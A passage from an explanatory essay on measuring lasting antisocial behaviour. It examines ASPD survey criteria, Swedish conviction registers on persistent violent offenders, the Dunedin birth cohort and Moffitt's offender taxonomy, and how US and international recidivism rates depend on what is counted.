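Critics object that the criteria reflect poverty, drug use and local policing as well as a person's values. Police arrest people more readily in some places than in others, often for possessing drugs, which need not violate anyone's rights. Someone with a criminal record may lack steady work because employers won't hire them. Addiction can lead people who would otherwise behave decently to lie, fall into debt and lose work. More than half of the people with ASPD in the NESARC follow-up group had also had a drug use disorder at some time, compared with about a tenth of all adults.

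Schnittker, Larimore and Lee (2020), in *Neither mad nor bad?*, tested part of this objection using interviews conducted around 2001 with 5,001 Americans. They counted anyone with three of the seven adult signs as a probable case, without requiring conduct disorder. Their overall rate of 14% is therefore comparable to the 15.9% of adults in the first NESARC who had the adult pattern, with or without conduct disorder, not to the 3.6% who had ASPD. They then removed the first sign, which covers both arrest and behavior that could have led to arrest.

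| Contact with the law | All seven signs | Without the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest and no arrestable behavior | under 1% | under 1% |
| Arrestable behavior, never arrested | 26% | 8% |
| Arrested, never incarcerated | 24% | 7% |
| Incarcerated for under 30 days | 36% | 13% |
| Incarcerated for 30 days or more | 46% | 19% |
| Everyone | 14% | 5% |

One of the seven signs accounts for well over half the cases. This is because it applies to 47% of adults and 63% reported another sign, irresponsibility. A person with both needs only one more for the diagnosis. Survey interviewers measured irresponsibility with general questions about keeping promises and meeting expectations, which most people sometimes fail to do.

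The same table gives some evidence that heavy policing does not drive the diagnosis. People who had been arrested were no more likely to qualify than people who had done something arrestable without being arrested, so the diagnosis depended on the behavior rather than the arrest. If heavy policing drove the diagnosis, black Americans should also have high rates, since about 49% of black men are arrested by the age of 23, compared with about 30% of Americans overall. But Compton and colleagues found that black respondents had about the same odds of ASPD as white respondents with similar income, education and other characteristics. This comparison would miss some of the effect of policing, because household surveys exclude prisoners.

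The reply is weaker on poverty and drugs. In the first NESARC, adults with incomes below $20,000 had about 1.6 times the odds of ASPD of those earning $70,000 or more, after adjusting for education. Antisocial behavior can make people poor, and poverty can make a missed payment or a lost job more likely, so a single survey can't show which came first. Requiring conduct disorder before age 15 partly addresses this by excluding people whose trouble began only with adult addiction or unemployment, but it doesn't rule out the effects of a poor or violent childhood.

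Even people who meet the criteria through genuine misconduct may not be indifferent to others. Only 5% of the people in Schnittker and colleagues' sample reported a lack of remorse. Martin, the invented brawler who is ashamed after every fight, would be a more typical case of ASPD than a remorseless predator. Defenders of the criteria can reply that conduct is easier to verify than feelings. The survey inferred remorse from agreement with statements such as "I usually feel bad when I hurt or upset someone", and a callous person has good reason to claim this. But if people answered even roughly honestly, indifference and lawbreaking are largely separate problems. About 4% of people who reported no arrestable behavior lacked remorse, compared with 3% of those who had served short sentences and no more than 10% of those who had served longer ones.

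## Repeat violent offenders in Sweden's national registers

Sweden's court records are unusually complete and, unlike surveys of antisocial personality disorder, don't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Every resident has a personal identity number, which lets researchers link the national register of convictions to registers of families, hospital stays and deaths.

In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* (2013), Falk, Wallinius and colleagues used these registers to follow all 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who were living there at age 15. They counted convictions for violence from 1973 to the end of 2004, when the people were 24 to 46 years old. Violence included crimes such as homicide, assault, robbery, threats, kidnapping and arson, but not sexual offenses. The counts are easier to trust than most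 because Swedish prosecutors can't bargain a violent charge down to a nonviolent one, and courts convict offenders with severe mental disorders instead of acquitting them as insane, so the counts include them.

### A small group with most of the convictions

| Violent convictions | People | Share of the cohort | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
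| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

In the cohort, 3.9% of people had at least one violent conviction. Falk and colleagues call people with three or more "persistent" offenders. These 24,342 people, 1.0% of the cohort, received 63.2% of the convictions. If the 234,383 convictions had been distributed randomly across the cohort, about 9% of people would have had at least one, but only about 350 people would have had three or more.

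The 1% figure depends partly on the cutoff, which Falk and colleagues chose after plotting the data, but convictions are clearly concentrated in a small group whichever cutoff is used. With a cutoff of two convictions, 1.7% of people would account for 78% of the convictions, and with a cutoff of four, 0.7% would account for 53%.

Men make up 94% of the persistent offenders. About 1.9% of the men and 0.1% of the women in the cohort are persistent offenders. Brothers and sisters mostly grow up with the same parents, so the overall 1% is a poor guide to how often a given kind of home produces a violent adult.

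Other Nordic data look similar. *Self-harm and violent criminality linked with parental death during childhood* followed a Danish cohort of 1.7 million people from age 15 for an average of about 15 years, during which 3.1% were convicted of a violent crime. *Offending Trajectories in Violent Offenders* (Tärnhäll, Björk and colleagues, 2022) used a general sample of 10,000 young Swedish men. By 2011, 77 of them had gone to prison for a violent or sexual offense, and those 77 had committed 23% of the sample's recorded crimes by the end of 2017.

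### The chance of another conviction

The counts that Falk and colleagues published also show how many people went on from each conviction to the next.

| Violent convictions so far | People who reached this number | Share who had another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,393,765 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 93,642 | 44% |
| 2 | 41,257 | 59% |
| 3 | 24,342 | 68% |
| 4 | 16,435 | 71% |
| 5 | 11,696 | 75% |
| 7 | 6,755 | 80% |
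| 11 | 2,812 | 83% |

The paper's text gives about 90% for the last of these, but in its table 2,320 of the 2,812 went on to a twelfth conviction, which is 83%.

One explanation for the rise is that convictions make people more likely to reoffend violently, for example by costing them jobs or putting them in prison with other offenders. But the rate would also rise if nobody changed and some people were higher-risk from the start. Suppose three-quarters of people with one violent conviction have a fixed 30% chance of another each time, and the remaining quarter have a fixed 85% chance. The lower-risk group drops out faster, so the overall rate goes from 44% to 57% to 70%, much like the real series. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the Swedish counts alone.

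Falk and colleagues also estimate that stopping every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 53% of all violent convictions. That is too high, because the 53% includes the first three convictions of people who reached a fourth, and those would have happened anyway. Fourth and later convictions number 75,142, or 32% of the total, which is still a large share for 0.7% of the population.

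"Persistent" may overstate how long some of these people kept offending, because the researchers had a date only for each person's first violent conviction. Three convictions in one year count the same as three spread over two decades. Still, the rest of the record suggests a longer pattern of offending. About 86% of persistent offenders also had convictions for theft, drugs or serious traffic offenses, and those with 11 or more violent convictions averaged about 51 convictions for other crimes. Of those with 11 or more violent convictions, 60% had their first between ages 15 and 18, compared with 27% of those with one or two. Studies that follow children as they grow up are better suited to explaining why some people persist from childhood.

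### What the parents' records explain

The registers contain nothing about how parents treated their children, but they do show which parents had convictions. For comparison, Falk and colleagues picked ten people without violent convictions for every violent offender, matched on sex and month of birth. About 19% of the persistent offenders had a parent with a violent conviction, against 3.4% of the comparison group. About 60% had a parent with a nonviolent conviction, against 30.7%. (The printed count for the comparison group actually gives 29.7%, which makes almost no difference below.)

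These figures run from the offender back to the parent. A rate of failure has to run the other way, from a kind of home to the share of its children who become persistent offenders. Bayes' rule makes the conversion:

P(persistent | no convicted parent) = P(no convicted parent | persistent) × P(persistent) / P(no convicted parent)

The steps are easier to follow with an imaginary 100,000 people who match the cohort:

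1. Of these, 1,017 are persistent offenders, 2,895 have one or two violent convictions, and 96,088 have none.
2. A parent with a violent conviction appears in 18.9% of the first group, 11.6% of the second and 3.4% of the third. Using the unrounded shares, that makes 193, 337 and 3,238 people, or about 3,770 altogether.
3. That leaves about 96,230 people without such a parent, and 824 of them are persistent offenders. Dividing gives 0.86%.

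The same steps work for nonviolent convictions.

| Parents' record | People | Persistent offenders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,017 | 1.0% |
| A parent convicted of violence | 3,770 | 193 | 5.1% |
| No parent convicted of violence | 96,230 | 824 | 0.86% |
| A parent convicted of a nonviolent crime | 31,540 | 607 | 1.9% |
| No parent convicted of a nonviolent crime | 68,460 | 410 | 0.60% |

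People with a parent convicted of a violent crime have six times the risk, but excluding them barely lowers the overall rate because there are so few of them. The published figures don't include how many people had parents with no convictions, violent or nonviolent. The rate for those people is between about 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on how much the groups of parents with violent and nonviolent convictions overlap. It is probably in the upper part of that range, because most people convicted of violence also have nonviolent convictions.

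Lykken thought that a small minority of incompetent parents produces most of the people who grow up unsocialized. In Sweden, four-fifths of the persistent violent offenders had no parent with a violent conviction. This doesn't show that Lykken was wrong about these offenders, because a violent conviction is a poor way to identify incompetent parents.

One source of error is that the comparison group only approximates the rest of the population. It was matched to the offenders by sex and birth date, so almost nine in ten of its members are men, and the matching also took siblings into account. A larger problem is that many parents' crimes seem to be missing from the registers. Berg, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in offspring with parental criminal convictions*, found that 9% of the 4.2 million children born in Sweden from 1973 to 2013 had a parent with a violent conviction,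 and another 34% had a parent with only nonviolent convictions. Järvinen, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Parental violent offending and offspring suicidal behavior*, also found 9%, counting only convictions before the child turned 10. Both teams included sexual offenses, which explains some of the gap from 3.4%. The gap also arises because the conviction register starts in 1973, when many parents of the people Falk and colleagues studied were already past the age at which violence is most common.

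If 9% of people actually had a violently convicted parent, and the registers missed the same proportion of those parents in every group, then nearly half of the persistent offenders had such a parent. With this rough correction, the rate of persistent offending among everyone else would be about 0.6% instead of 0.86%.

Even a complete record of a parent's convictions would be a crude measure of a child's upbringing. Berg and colleagues found that a quarter of convicted fathers had their first conviction more than 12 years before the child was born. A man fined for drunk driving at 20 may be a good father at 33. A convicted father may also never have lived with his child, and many harmful parents have no convictions. Tärnhäll and colleagues interviewed 266 young men in prison for violent or sexual offenses and checked their files. About 40% had suffered repeated violence at home, and about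 40% had a parent who abused alcohol or drugs, but only about a quarter had a parent with a known criminal history. About a quarter had also lived in a foster home, while only 3 to 4% of Swedes have ever been placed in any form of care outside their home.

Homes like these stay in the "no convicted parent" rows of the table and push the rates up. The figures of 0.86% and 0.60% therefore probably overestimate how often an adequate upbringing ends in persistent violence. Upbringing also doesn't explain all of the difference between the rows, because parents pass on genes as well as habits. Twin and adoption studies address this problem.

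Parents' records are much less useful for predicting which violent offenders will persist. Falk and colleagues compared persistent offenders with people who had one or two violent convictions, adjusting for 14 factors. A parent's violent conviction raised the odds of persistence by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for being male and 2.3 for having a personality disorder. The other parental factors hardly mattered. But the adjustment included the offenders' own drug crimes, thefts and truancy. If bad parenting leads to violence partly through these, the adjustment hides some of its effect.

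### Why psychosis explains little of it

Psychosis can leave people unable to understand or control what they are doing, which is a different problem from never having acquired decent values. If psychosis caused most serious violence, conviction rates would provide little evidence about socialization.

Fazel and Grann (2006) tested this in *The Population Impact of Severe Mental Illness on Violent Crime*, using Swedish registers for 1988 to 2000. They identified 98,082 people who had left a hospital with a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychosis, about 1.4% of the population. Of these patients, 6.6% had a violent conviction during the period, against 1.8% of the general population. Over the 13 years there were 45 violent crimes per 1,000 inhabitants, and about 43 per 1,000 among people who had never been hospitalized with these illnesses. The difference, 2.4 before rounding, is the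 number attributable to severe mental illness, or 5.2% of the total.

The share was higher for homicide and attempted homicide, at 18%, but those made up only 0.6% of violent crimes. The method assumes that the illness causes all of the patients' extra violence. Many of them also abuse alcohol or drugs, so 5.2% may be too high. Leaving out people who were ill but never admitted to a hospital lowers the estimate, though Fazel and Grann thought they were at most a tenth of all cases. Senior, Fazel and Tsiachristas (2020) estimated 5.3% for England and Wales in *The economic impact of violence perpetration in severe mental illness*, including violence that never led to a conviction. Their interval runs from about 3% to 10%, and they took some of their risk figures from Sweden, so the agreement is weaker support for the Swedish estimate than it looks.

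Major mental disorders such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder don't explain the persistent group either. Only 3.9% of persistent offenders had a hospital diagnosis of one, and excluding everyone with such a diagnosis would lower the rate of persistent offending from 1.02% to 0.98%. Far more of them, 35%, had a substance use disorder, compared with 1.6% of the comparison group. Those figures don't show whether the drinking and drug use came before the violence.

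### What the convictions leave out

Most violence never leads to a conviction. In the *Swedish Crime Survey 2025* (Helldén, Isufi and colleagues, 2025), 2.6% of people aged 16 to 84, or over 200,000 people, said that someone had assaulted them during 2024, and about 0.5% had injuries that needed treatment. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå, 2017) estimated that victims reported 26% of all offenses against the person to the police in 2015, and 61% of serious assaults. Brå's *Processed offences* shows that 11% of the offenses against life and health that the authorities dealt with in 2025 ended in a charge or its equivalent. The convictions that Falk and colleagues counted are older than these figures, and the share of cases solved may have been different then.

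Because of this gap, the share of Swedes who have ever committed a violent offense must be well above 3.9%, since a man who punched a stranger once, at 19, most likely never went to court. The gap also probably makes violence look more concentrated than it is. Someone who is violent every few months will probably get caught eventually, and police tend to look first at people they already know, so the register includes a larger share of frequent offenders than of occasional ones.

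Leaving out sexual offenses matters less. *Parental and perinatal risk factors for sexual offending in men* covers 13,773 convicted sex offenders born in Sweden from 1973 to 1995, 55% of whom also had a conviction for nonsexual violence. Adding the other 45% would have increased the number of violent offenders born in those years by only about 4%. Falk and colleagues also left out first-generation immigrants, whose records were incomplete, so the rates describe people born in Sweden, including the children of immigrants. The follow-up was short for the youngest people, and a third of the violent offenders were first convicted of a violent crime at 24 or later, so lifetime rates will be somewhat above 3.9% and 1.0%.

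The study had no data on income or class, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from poverty. A register of violence also leaves out people like Anna, the invented finance director, who has harmed many people but never violently.

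## A New Zealand birth cohort followed from childhood

The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study can show what violent offenders were like as children, which Swedish conviction records can't. Its researchers enrolled 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973, or 91% of those eligible. They have interviewed and examined the participants every few years since age three, questioned parents and teachers, and searched police records.

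This study has lost very few of its members, which matters because long studies tend to lose the people whose lives go worst. About 95% of the living members took part at age 38. *Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging* (Langevin, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 938 of the 997 still alive at 45 took part at that age.

### Moffitt's two kinds of offender

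Antisocial behavior is very stable in some people, yet it becomes almost ten times as common during adolescence and then declines. To explain both facts, the psychologist Terrie Moffitt, one of the study's leading researchers, proposed in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (1993) that teenage crime figures combine two groups with different histories.

Life-course-persistent offenders misbehave at every age, in ways that change with their opportunities. They may hit and bite at 4, shoplift at 10, steal cars at 16 and commit robbery at 22. Moffitt traced this to small deficits in the infant's nervous system, which can come from genes, drug use in pregnancy, poor nutrition or a difficult birth. The child is restless, impulsive and slow with language, and so is hard to raise. Such children are also more likely to have parents who are poor, impatient or impulsive.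 Parent and child provoke each other, and some parents gradually give up on discipline. Other children then reject the child, who gets little practice at getting along with people. By adulthood, school failure, addiction or a criminal record has left few alternatives to crime.

In this theory, the harm comes mostly from the combination of a vulnerable child and a bad environment. Moffitt found some support for this among 536 Dunedin boys. The 75 with both low neuropsychological scores and adverse homes had an average aggression score more than four times that of boys with only one of these problems.

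Adolescence-limited offenders have ordinary childhoods, start breaking the law around puberty and stop as young adults. Moffitt attributes this to a "maturity gap", in which teenagers are biologically adult years before society lets them earn a living, marry or make their own decisions. They see that persistently antisocial classmates have money, sexual experience and freedom from their parents, so they copy those classmates. Angering parents and teachers adds to the appeal because it proves independence. Once they take on adult roles, they have more to lose from crime, and they have the social skills to do something else. Leo, the invented 14-year-old who breaks into cars with his friends, could be one of them.

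Moffitt classed 5% of the Dunedin boys as markedly antisocial at age 11 and 32% at age 15. By 15, the newly antisocial boys broke as many kinds of laws as the boys who had been in trouble since preschool. They also broke laws and appeared in juvenile court just as often, so the two groups could be distinguished only by their childhood records.

### The groups as adults

In 1993 nobody had yet followed such a sample from preschool to midlife, and Moffitt called her two types hypothetical. Odgers, Moffitt and colleagues later tested them in *Female and male antisocial trajectories*, using a statistical model that groups people by how their behavior changes over time. The model used six behaviors: fighting, bullying, destroying property, lying, stealing and truancy. The records ran from age 7 to 26 for men but stopped at 15 for women, because the same questions seemed to measure something different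 in older girls.

The best-fitting model had four groups. The conviction averages in the last column come from Langevin and colleagues, who did not report one for the childhood-limited group.

| Group | Share of men | Share of women | Men with a violent conviction, ages 26–32 | Average convictions, ages 26–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent from childhood | 10.5% | 7.5% | 32.7% | 5.3 |
| Adolescent-onset | 19.6% | 17.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
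| Childhood-limited | 24.3% | 20.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Low throughout | 45.6% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.31 |

The persistent group did worst at 32 on most measures, including mental health, work and money. But two-thirds of its men had no violent conviction in those six years, and about 40% showed none of the kinds of violence that Odgers and colleagues counted, which included hitting a partner or a child. So the 10.5% is the share of boys whose misconduct lasted into their twenties, and it overstates the share who became dangerous men.

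Convictions are an even poorer measure of violence among the women. Only 3% of the persistent women had a violent conviction between ages 26 and 32, but 45% reported physically abusing a partner in the past year and 42% reported hitting or hurting a child in anger. In the low group, 13% reported abusing a partner and 14% reported hitting or hurting a child. The very low rate of persistent violent offending among Swedish women probably leaves out some violence of this kind.

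Langevin and colleagues tracked 19 physical measures, such as blood pressure, lung function and gum health, through the age-45 assessment. They found that the persistent group had aged about 4.3 years more than the low group since their mid-twenties. Smoking, illness, prison, poverty and childhood adversity together accounted for the difference. Moffitt (2023) gave 2024 to 2026 as the dates for the next assessment, at age 52.

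### What became of the two-group scheme

The childhood-limited group was a surprise because the 1993 theory did not include children who behave badly and then stop before their teens. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* reports that several later studies have confirmed that the group exists.

Odgers and colleagues renamed the "adolescence-limited" group "adolescent-onset" because the men in it continued to have fairly high levels of misconduct into adulthood. At 32, 23% of these men reported a violent act in the past year against someone other than a partner or child, compared with 3% of the low group. The women in the adolescent-onset group had far fewer problems with violence. *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* reports a similar pattern in Britons born in 1970. By 46, both the persistent and the adolescent-onset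 groups had a higher risk of arrest and other problems, while the childhood-limited group had mostly done well.

Moffitt's explanation for the late starters is also in doubt. *Population-Level Transitions in Observed Difficulties Through Childhood and Adolescence* identified one route to antisocial behavior at 17 that began by age 5 and another that began at 11, much as she would predict. But the best predictor of the later route was a caregiver's poor mental health, which her theory that late starters are rebelling against adult privilege does not predict. In another cohort, *Conduct Problem Trajectories Between Age 4 and 17* found that the persistent group was the worst adjusted in early adulthood but not significantly more aggressive or rule-breaking than the other two antisocial groups.

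In *Male Antisocial Behaviour in Adolescence and Beyond*, Moffitt looks back on the scheme after 25 years and concludes that it is "standing the test of time". Its description of early, lasting trouble has held up better than its prediction of recovery. A model built to sort people into groups will produce groups even where people differ only by degree, so the percentages depend on the model as well as on the children.

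### Persistent offenders and their homes

The Dunedin records contain more information about upbringing than the Swedish registers do. Odgers and colleagues counted children as maltreated if they had experienced at least two of the following: rejection by their mother at age three, harsh discipline, repeated changes of caregiver, physical abuse and sexual abuse. This applied to 24% of the persistent boys and 2% of the low group.

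Based on the figures for the four groups, about 42 of the 526 boys were maltreated. About 13 of them (31%) became persistent offenders in this sense, compared with 42 of the other 484 (8.7%). The maltreated boys' risk was more than three times as high, but excluding them lowers the overall rate only from 10.5% to 8.7%.

Many of the boys in the remaining 8.7% grew up with poverty, family conflict or inconsistent discipline, and 31% of all the persistent boys had a parent with a criminal conviction. The 8.7% therefore doesn't measure how often socialization fails in good homes. These figures also can't separate the effects of the home from those of genes.

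### A fifth of the cohort and four-fifths of the convictions

The finding that a few offenders commit most offenses goes back to a 1972 study by Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin. They examined the Philadelphia police records of 9,945 boys born in 1945 and found that about 6% of the boys accounted for more than half of the offenses. (Moffitt's paper gives this as 6% of the offenders, but the figure usually refers to all the boys.) Violent convictions in Sweden are even more concentrated.

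Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population*, looked for a similar concentration in Dunedin and asked whether they could have predicted it. They had records for 940 people up to age 38 and measured eight things that cost society money: welfare benefits, children living without their father, smoking, excess weight, nights in the hospital, prescriptions, injury claims and criminal convictions. They identified the fifth of the cohort that ranked highest on each measure. The 207 people in the top fifth on three or more measures made up 22% of the cohort and had 81% of its convictions.

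A person could be in that 22% because of obesity, hospital stays and prescriptions without ever having harmed anyone, so the figure is not a rate of criminality. A different 20% grouping, based only on convictions, had 97% of the cohort's convictions, which included shoplifting, drug possession and unpaid fines as well as violence.

Four childhood measures predicted who would join the group: a poor family, maltreatment, low IQ and low self-control, all recorded over roughly the first decade of life. Caspi and colleagues also tried to predict this from a single 45-minute examination at age three, which they called a test of "brain health", though it included no brain scan. According to the paper's supplement, Caspi's *A small segment of the population with large economic burden*, a neurologist checked reflexes and gait, other tests covered vocabulary, comprehension and movement, and the examiner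 rated how restless, impulsive and easily frustrated the child was.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person in the group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The four childhood measures scored 0.87, and the examination at age three scored 0.79.

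Those scores overstate how well the tests predict, for two reasons. They compare the 207 people in three or more top fifths with the 284 in none, leaving out the 449 in between. The models also included each person's sex and the time they later spent abroad, when they used few New Zealand services. Time abroad can't be known when a child is three. Without that information, the score for the examination at three falls to 0.69 and the score for the four measures to 0.83.

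### What the accuracy means for one child

The supplement has a more realistic analysis, because a doctor examining three-year-olds cannot leave out the children in the middle. It divides all 940 people into a high-cost group of 157 and a remainder of 783. The AUC is then 0.73 for the examination at age three and 0.81 for the four measures.

An AUC alone does not determine the number of errors, so the table below also relies on the assumptions that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups and that the cutoff makes the two error rates equal. Under these assumptions, a test with an AUC of 0.73 correctly flags about 67% of the future high-cost group and wrongly flags about 33% of everyone else.

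| Test | Hits | False alarms | Missed | Flagged children who join the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination at three, middle left out | 148 of 207 | 81 of 284 | 59 | 65% |
| Examination at three, whole cohort | 105 of 157 | 260 of 783 | 52 | 29% |
| Four measures, whole cohort | 115 of 157 | 209 of 783 | 42 | 35% |

In the whole cohort, a child flagged at three has a 29% chance of joining the high-cost group, compared with 17% for the average child and 9% for an unflagged child. That could help a government decide where to offer preschool programs, but predicting that a particular flagged child will join the group would be wrong about seven times in ten. These figures still include the improvement in prediction from knowing about time abroad. *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population* (2016), a Duke University fact sheet from the research team, warns against stigmatizing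 children and notes that the result comes from one cohort and needs replication.

Predicting crime alone is harder. A model using the examination at age three scored 0.72 at predicting who would be in the top fifth for convictions, but most of that score may come from sex and time spent abroad. The same kind of model scored 0.74 for injury claims, even though the examination did not significantly predict them.

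About 70% of the boys with marked conduct problems in childhood did not persist, so predicting persistent antisocial behavior for these childhood-limited boys would have been a false alarm. At age three, examiners had rated 21% of them as undercontrolled, compared with 17% of the persistent boys. Family history and later diagnoses separated the two groups better. About 10% of the childhood-limited boys had a convicted parent, compared with 31% of the persistent boys, and 12% had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, compared with 38%. *Association of subcortical gray-matter volumes with life-course-persistent antisocial behavior* reports that the childhood-limited group committed only minor and occasional crime as adults.

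### Why a snapshot overstates lasting failure

When the Dunedin researchers interviewed the cohort at 18, only 7% of the boys reported no delinquency. If any lawbreaking counted as failed socialization, then socialization would have failed in nearly all of them.

Even with a stricter threshold, a survey of the boys at 15 would have counted 32% as markedly antisocial, six times the 5% who had been antisocial since early childhood. Odgers and colleagues found a larger persistent group, but the survey would still have overcounted it about threefold. Lifetime diagnoses that count anything since age 15 can overcount in the same way.

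Moffitt cites research showing that almost 85% of former delinquents have given up crime by age 28. That figure covers everyone who offended when young, including many who offended only lightly. Released prisoners are rearrested at much higher rates.

It is less clear whether those who stop had decent values all along. The late starters had behaved normally throughout childhood, which suggests that they had learned to care about other people and set this aside for a few years. But in Moffitt's theory, they start and stop offending because of what they stand to gain or lose by it. A young man who quits stealing because he could lose his job may be responding only to social enforcement.

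Counts of crime in middle age, by contrast, can understate antisocial behavior. Moffitt cites evidence that criminal psychopaths commit fewer arrestable offenses from about 40, while their personality traits persist until at least 69. In an English study she describes, half of the persistent offenders said at 32 that they had hit their wives. Some of the apparent improvement with age may therefore be a shift in violence from the street to the home, where police usually don't see it.

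## Released prisoners and what recidivism measures

Most people who leave an American prison are arrested again within a few years, although most people who break the law in their teens stop by their late twenties. Recidivism means a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment after an earlier sentence. Its rate depends heavily on which of these researchers count and whom they follow, so a high rate does not by itself prove that some people never acquired decent values and never will.

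### American release cohorts

The longest national follow-up is the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021). The Bureau sampled 73,600 people to represent the roughly 409,000 whom those states released that year, then checked state and FBI records covering the ten years after their release. Within three years, 66% had been arrested again, and within ten years, 82% had. About 61% returned to prison within ten years, either with a new sentence or for violating parole or probation.

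The 82% counts anyone arrested at least once in ten years. The share arrested in any single year was lower, falling from 43% in the first year to 29% in the fifth and 22% in the tenth (Durose 2022, *Recidivism of State Prisoners Released in 2008 and 2012*). The ten yearly shares add up to 294%, so the average person was arrested in about three of the ten years. Each share is of the whole cohort, including people with earlier arrests, so the decline doesn't come from the riskiest people dropping out of the count. Part of the decline may come from people being back in prison, but it also fits the Dunedin evidence that crime falls with age.

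In January 2026 the Bureau relaunched its online tool for these statistics, the *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, but the newest cohort in it is still the one released in 2012, which covers 34 states and about 408,000 people. Forty states have published more recent figures, according to the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), but these don't form a national study.

| Within five years of release | Released 2005 | Released 2008 | Released 2012 |
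|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 77% | 75% | 71% |
| Arrest for a violent offense | 28% | 29% | 28% |

The Bureau cautions in *Recidivism and Reentry* against comparing the 2012 results directly with earlier ones, partly because the prison population and the set of states changed. Even so, returns to prison seem to have fallen much faster than arrests. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Recidivism Rates*, 30.4% of the 2005 cohort returned to prison within a year, compared with 19.9% of the 2012 cohort. The rate fell by a third while arrests for violent crimes did not change, which suggests that the authorities became less willing to send people back. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court required California to shrink its prison population, and the national share of prison admissions from parole and probation violations then fell.

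The choice of event matters just as much within one cohort. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) uses the Bureau's data to show that, within five years of release, 71% of the 2012 cohort had a new arrest, 54% had a new conviction and 46% had returned to prison. About 54% were arrested for a "public order" offense, the most common category, which includes weapons charges, drunk driving, disorderly conduct, missed court dates and parole violations. The 28% arrested for a violent offense is a better measure of lasting disregard for other people's rights. Even among people who had been in prison for violence, only 32% were arrested for another violent offense within five years.

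### Counting releases and counting people

Those rates describe everyone who left prison in a particular year. In *American prisons are not a revolving door* (2014), William Rhodes, an economist who worked on the Bureau's prison data, argues that this makes prisoners in general look more likely to return than they are. He compares the problem to surveying shoppers at a mall entrance, where an interviewer will meet regulars far more often than people who come once a year, and will overestimate how often the average shopper visits. Similarly, a person who goes to prison five times has five chances to appear in a year's releases.

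For example, suppose 1,000 people leave prison for the first time. Of these, 667 never return, and the other 333 return three times each, so each of them is released four times.

| Group | People | Releases | Releases followed by a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never return | 667 | 667 | 0 |
| Return three times | 333 | 1,332 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,999 | 999 |

Half of the releases (999 of 1,999) lead to a return to prison, although only a third of the people ever go back, because those people account for 67% of the releases.

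To correct for this, researchers can weight each person in a release cohort by one divided by their number of releases, so someone with four releases counts as a quarter of a person each time. *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program* (Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues, 2019) applied these weights to 15 years of records from 16 states. Weighting lowered the share of people released in 2000 who had returned to prison by the end of 2014 from 57% to 35%, so about two in three had not gone back by then. An earlier analysis of 17 states over 13 years gave nearly the same result, with 68% never returning, 20% returning once and 11% returning more than once.

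The two-in-three figure may be somewhat too high, because 15 years is only part of an adult life. A man who served three terms in the 1990s and left prison for the last time in 2001 counts as someone who never returned. Rhodes and colleagues consider this bias small, but the figures are lower in two states where they had longer records. Georgia's records go back to 1971. Among 49,888 people born between 1965 and 1970 who had left a Georgia prison at least once, 54% never returned. In Illinois, the figure was 47% for people born between 1972 and 1977. Both groups were young when American crime was near its peak in the early 1990s, so they may be unusual. A cautious estimate is that roughly half to two-thirds of Americans who go to prison never go back.

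The Georgia figures also show that the size of the correction depends on how often repeaters return. They imply that about 51% of releases led to a return, while 46% of people ever returned. The gap is much smaller than in the example because Georgia's repeaters returned an average of 2.2 times rather than three. Repeaters were still heavily overrepresented in Georgia's release cohorts, since only 26% of the people released in a typical year never returned at any time. But many of those repeaters had already made most of their returns.

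People who never return to prison can still commit crimes. Rhodes and colleagues counted only returns in the same state that lasted more than 30 days, and many people are arrested again without going back to prison. On the other hand, Rhodes thinks most people who return just once do so for a technical violation, which means breaking a condition of their release, such as by missing an appointment or failing a drug test.

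That explanation probably applies to fewer of them than it appears to. The National Academies cite a study of more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003 and 2004, in which 65% involved alleged crimes and the rest were purely technical. In a 2004 survey of state prisoners, 68% of those in prison for a technical violation said that it had followed an arrest for a new crime. Officials often find it easier to return a parolee to prison for breaking the conditions of parole than to prosecute the new offense. A "technical" return therefore often involves an alleged crime that no criminal court has tried.

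Whether to count releases or people depends on the question. Counting releases suits a prison director who needs to know how many of this year's releases will return, or anyone estimating the risk that a particular cohort poses to the public. For a question about people's values, it makes more sense to count people, because counting releases can count the same man several times.

### Comparing countries

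*Criminal recidivism rates globally* (Yukhnenko, Farouki and Fazel, 2023), the latest international review, reports figures for released prisoners in 33 countries. The share with a new conviction within two years was lowest in Norway, at 17.6%, and highest in Australia, at 54.9%. Yukhnenko and colleagues advise against using such figures to rank prison systems, although Norway is often cited as proof that humane prisons change people.

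Published recidivism rates for the same country can differ widely. In the 2023 review, Denmark and Sweden both have two-year reconviction rates of about 32%. An earlier edition, *A systematic review of criminal recidivism rates worldwide* (Yukhnenko, Sridhar and Fazel, 2019), gave 63% for Denmark and 61% for Sweden. The cohorts were only five to seven years apart, and nothing suggests that either country halved its reoffending in that time. The two editions used different official statistics, which probably counted different things.

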